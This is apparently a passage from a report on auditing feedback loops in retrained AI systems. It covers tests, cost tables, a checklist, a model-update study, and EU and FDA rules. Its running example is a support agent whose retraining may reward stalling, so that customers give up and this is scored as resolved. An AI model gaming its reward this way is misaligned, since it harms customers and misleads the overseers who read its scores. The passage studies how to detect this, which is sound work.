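For the support agent, the team could include questions that the agent can solve only 30% of the time. If the agent answers wrongly, the customer asks for a person. If it keeps asking the customer to rephrase, half of the customers give up and the other half ask for a person. A solved problem scores 1 and a handover scores 0:

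| What the agent does | Average score if giving up counts as resolved | Average score if giving up counts as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hands over at once | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps asking the customer to rephrase | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The team then runs, say, 20 rounds of retraining with each scoring method, using the same filters and release decisions as the live pipeline. If stalling spreads only when a customer giving up counts as resolved, the pipeline has learned to drive customers away. The test has to include the release decisions because the learners in the Krueger experiments almost always passed until an outer loop began copying the best performers. The team can also rotate versions between groups of customers, a form of context swapping.

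The test can miss a reward for stalling if the agent never stalls, because the agent then can't learn from that reward. The team can start with a version that stalls in 5% of conversations and see whether retraining increases that share. A smaller model would take less compute to test, but it might not learn a strategy that the live model could.

Auditors also need to check how simulated customers are set up to react. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) used a language model to play users whose reactions continuously updated the model under test. Some of these users were told to give only positive feedback, accept refusals without objection and never ask for changes. The paper argues that misalignment can build up even from benign feedback. However, a test with such users can't show whether an agent learns to avoid complaints, because they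 never complain.

One way to check this is the test in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which measures whether simulated users criticise the assistant at the same points as real users in 4,000 held-out conversations. The support team could run the same test on its own conversations. It would also have to check that simulated customers give up when real ones do, which is harder because a log records only that a customer left, not whether they gave up.

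### How well each step is supported, and what it costs

In the table, "tested" means that researchers ran an experiment on the practice, "reported" means that a company describes using it, and "inferred" means that it follows from the cases. The costs are rough estimates for the support agent.

| Practice | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| List and trace reactions | Inferred | Several days of staff time for each audit |
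| Apply the three conditions | Inferred | A short trial for each doubtful reaction |
| Count and review discarded cases | Inferred from Cursor's fault | About 200 reviews per filter |
| Compare paired rates | Reported in part, since Cursor tracked its edit rate and Intercom released a recontact measure | Matching customers across channels and waiting a week |
| Keep release measures out of training | Reported by Meta, and OpenAI tested its replay method | Computing time, grading and delayed releases |
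| Hold monitors back | Inferred | A lost training signal |
| Check a random slice | Tested in fraud simulations | About 83 hours a week at five minutes per conversation |
| Rehearse the update rule | Tested on toy problems and simulated users, but no company reports using it on its own pipeline | A customer simulator and 40 training runs |

The random slice is the most expensive item to keep running, since 83 hours a week is about two full-time jobs. A company that can't afford it could check 200 conversations a week and pool the results from five weeks. This would give the same precision, but the agent would go through five versions in that time.

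These steps barely cover how to ask customers for feedback, and *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found little research on the question. Adding an "I gave up" button might help more than any of the statistics above, but only if people who have given up would press it.

### Checklists that a pipeline can pass with a reward channel

*The ML Test Score* contains 28 tests in four groups covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so good monitoring can't make up for untested data. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them.

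Several of the tests would help with this audit. One is to have people label a sample of live inputs and to hold back some of those labels to check the model's predictions. Another is to look for slow declines over many versions as well as sudden drops from the previous version.

But none of the 28 tests checks whether the model's outputs affect its training data, although Sculley, who had warned about feedback loops in 2015, helped write the checklist. The support agent's team could automate every test and score 7, above the 5 that marks "exceptional" testing, while its release rule still rewarded stalling.

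*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer framework for examining what changes between model versions. The data were about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, and the model predicted whether someone would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar in a week. The researchers compared four strategies: training on all past data, training on a random sample of it, training on the most recent batch alone, and never retraining. They tested each version on the next batch of patients and on a fixed group kept out of training.

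Training on all past data gave an average AUROC of about 0.65. Training on only the most recent batch gave 0.61, no better than never retraining. The support agent learns only from last week's conversations, so a longer history would probably make it more stable, but it would also preserve the effects of any reward channel that had already distorted the data.

The framework also measures the flip rate, the share of cases where two consecutive versions give different predictions. This rate ranged from 0 to 7%. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and overall accuracy did not always reveal such differences. The support team could run consecutive versions on the same old conversations and count how often their decisions about handing over differ.

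Bilionis and colleagues replayed data from completed clinical trials, so no patient or clinician could react to a prediction, and the labels came from glucose sensors instead of anyone's opinion. The framework can therefore detect that an update changed the model's decisions, but it can't show whether people's reactions caused the change. A channel that shifts decisions slightly each week could also keep the flip rate low.

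### Legal rules in Europe and the United States

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence "input for future operations". They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards. Most systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August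 2030. A company might argue that weekly retraining on new data leaves the design unchanged.

The Act misses much of what this audit looks for. An ordinary support agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 would not cover it. Its wording on feedback loops concerns biased outputs that become inputs, and the Act's introductory text links such loops to discrimination, but a release rule that favours flattering versions may involve neither. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property, but a slow rise in customers giving up would not qualify. Article 15 prescribes no particular test, so companies are free to use a weak one.

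The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get advance approval for specified updates through a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the updates, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it should also cover retraining triggers, monitoring in real use and rollback criteria.

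The December 2024 edition of the FDA's nonbinding guidance is more practical than Article 15. It asks manufacturers to keep test data away from the people developing the model and to explain how they will avoid overfitting to test data they reuse. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which would catch gradual declines that a comparison with the previous version alone can miss. An update that fails its tests should not go ahead unless the manufacturer can resolve the failure.

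One of its example questions, which comes close to the problem of reward channels, is whether errors in the reference labels are independent of the device's errors or tend to coincide with them. Suppose a device is wrong in 10% of cases, and the clinicians who label the test data repeat half of its errors because they have seen its output. The measured error rate would be only 5%. A manufacturer that answered the question honestly would probably discover that the device had influenced the labels used to test it.

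The guidance's questions about collecting new data do not cover whether the device's earlier outputs changed patients' treatment. A plan could therefore satisfy them and still let the manufacturer retrain a model on successful treatments that look like false alarms. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan.
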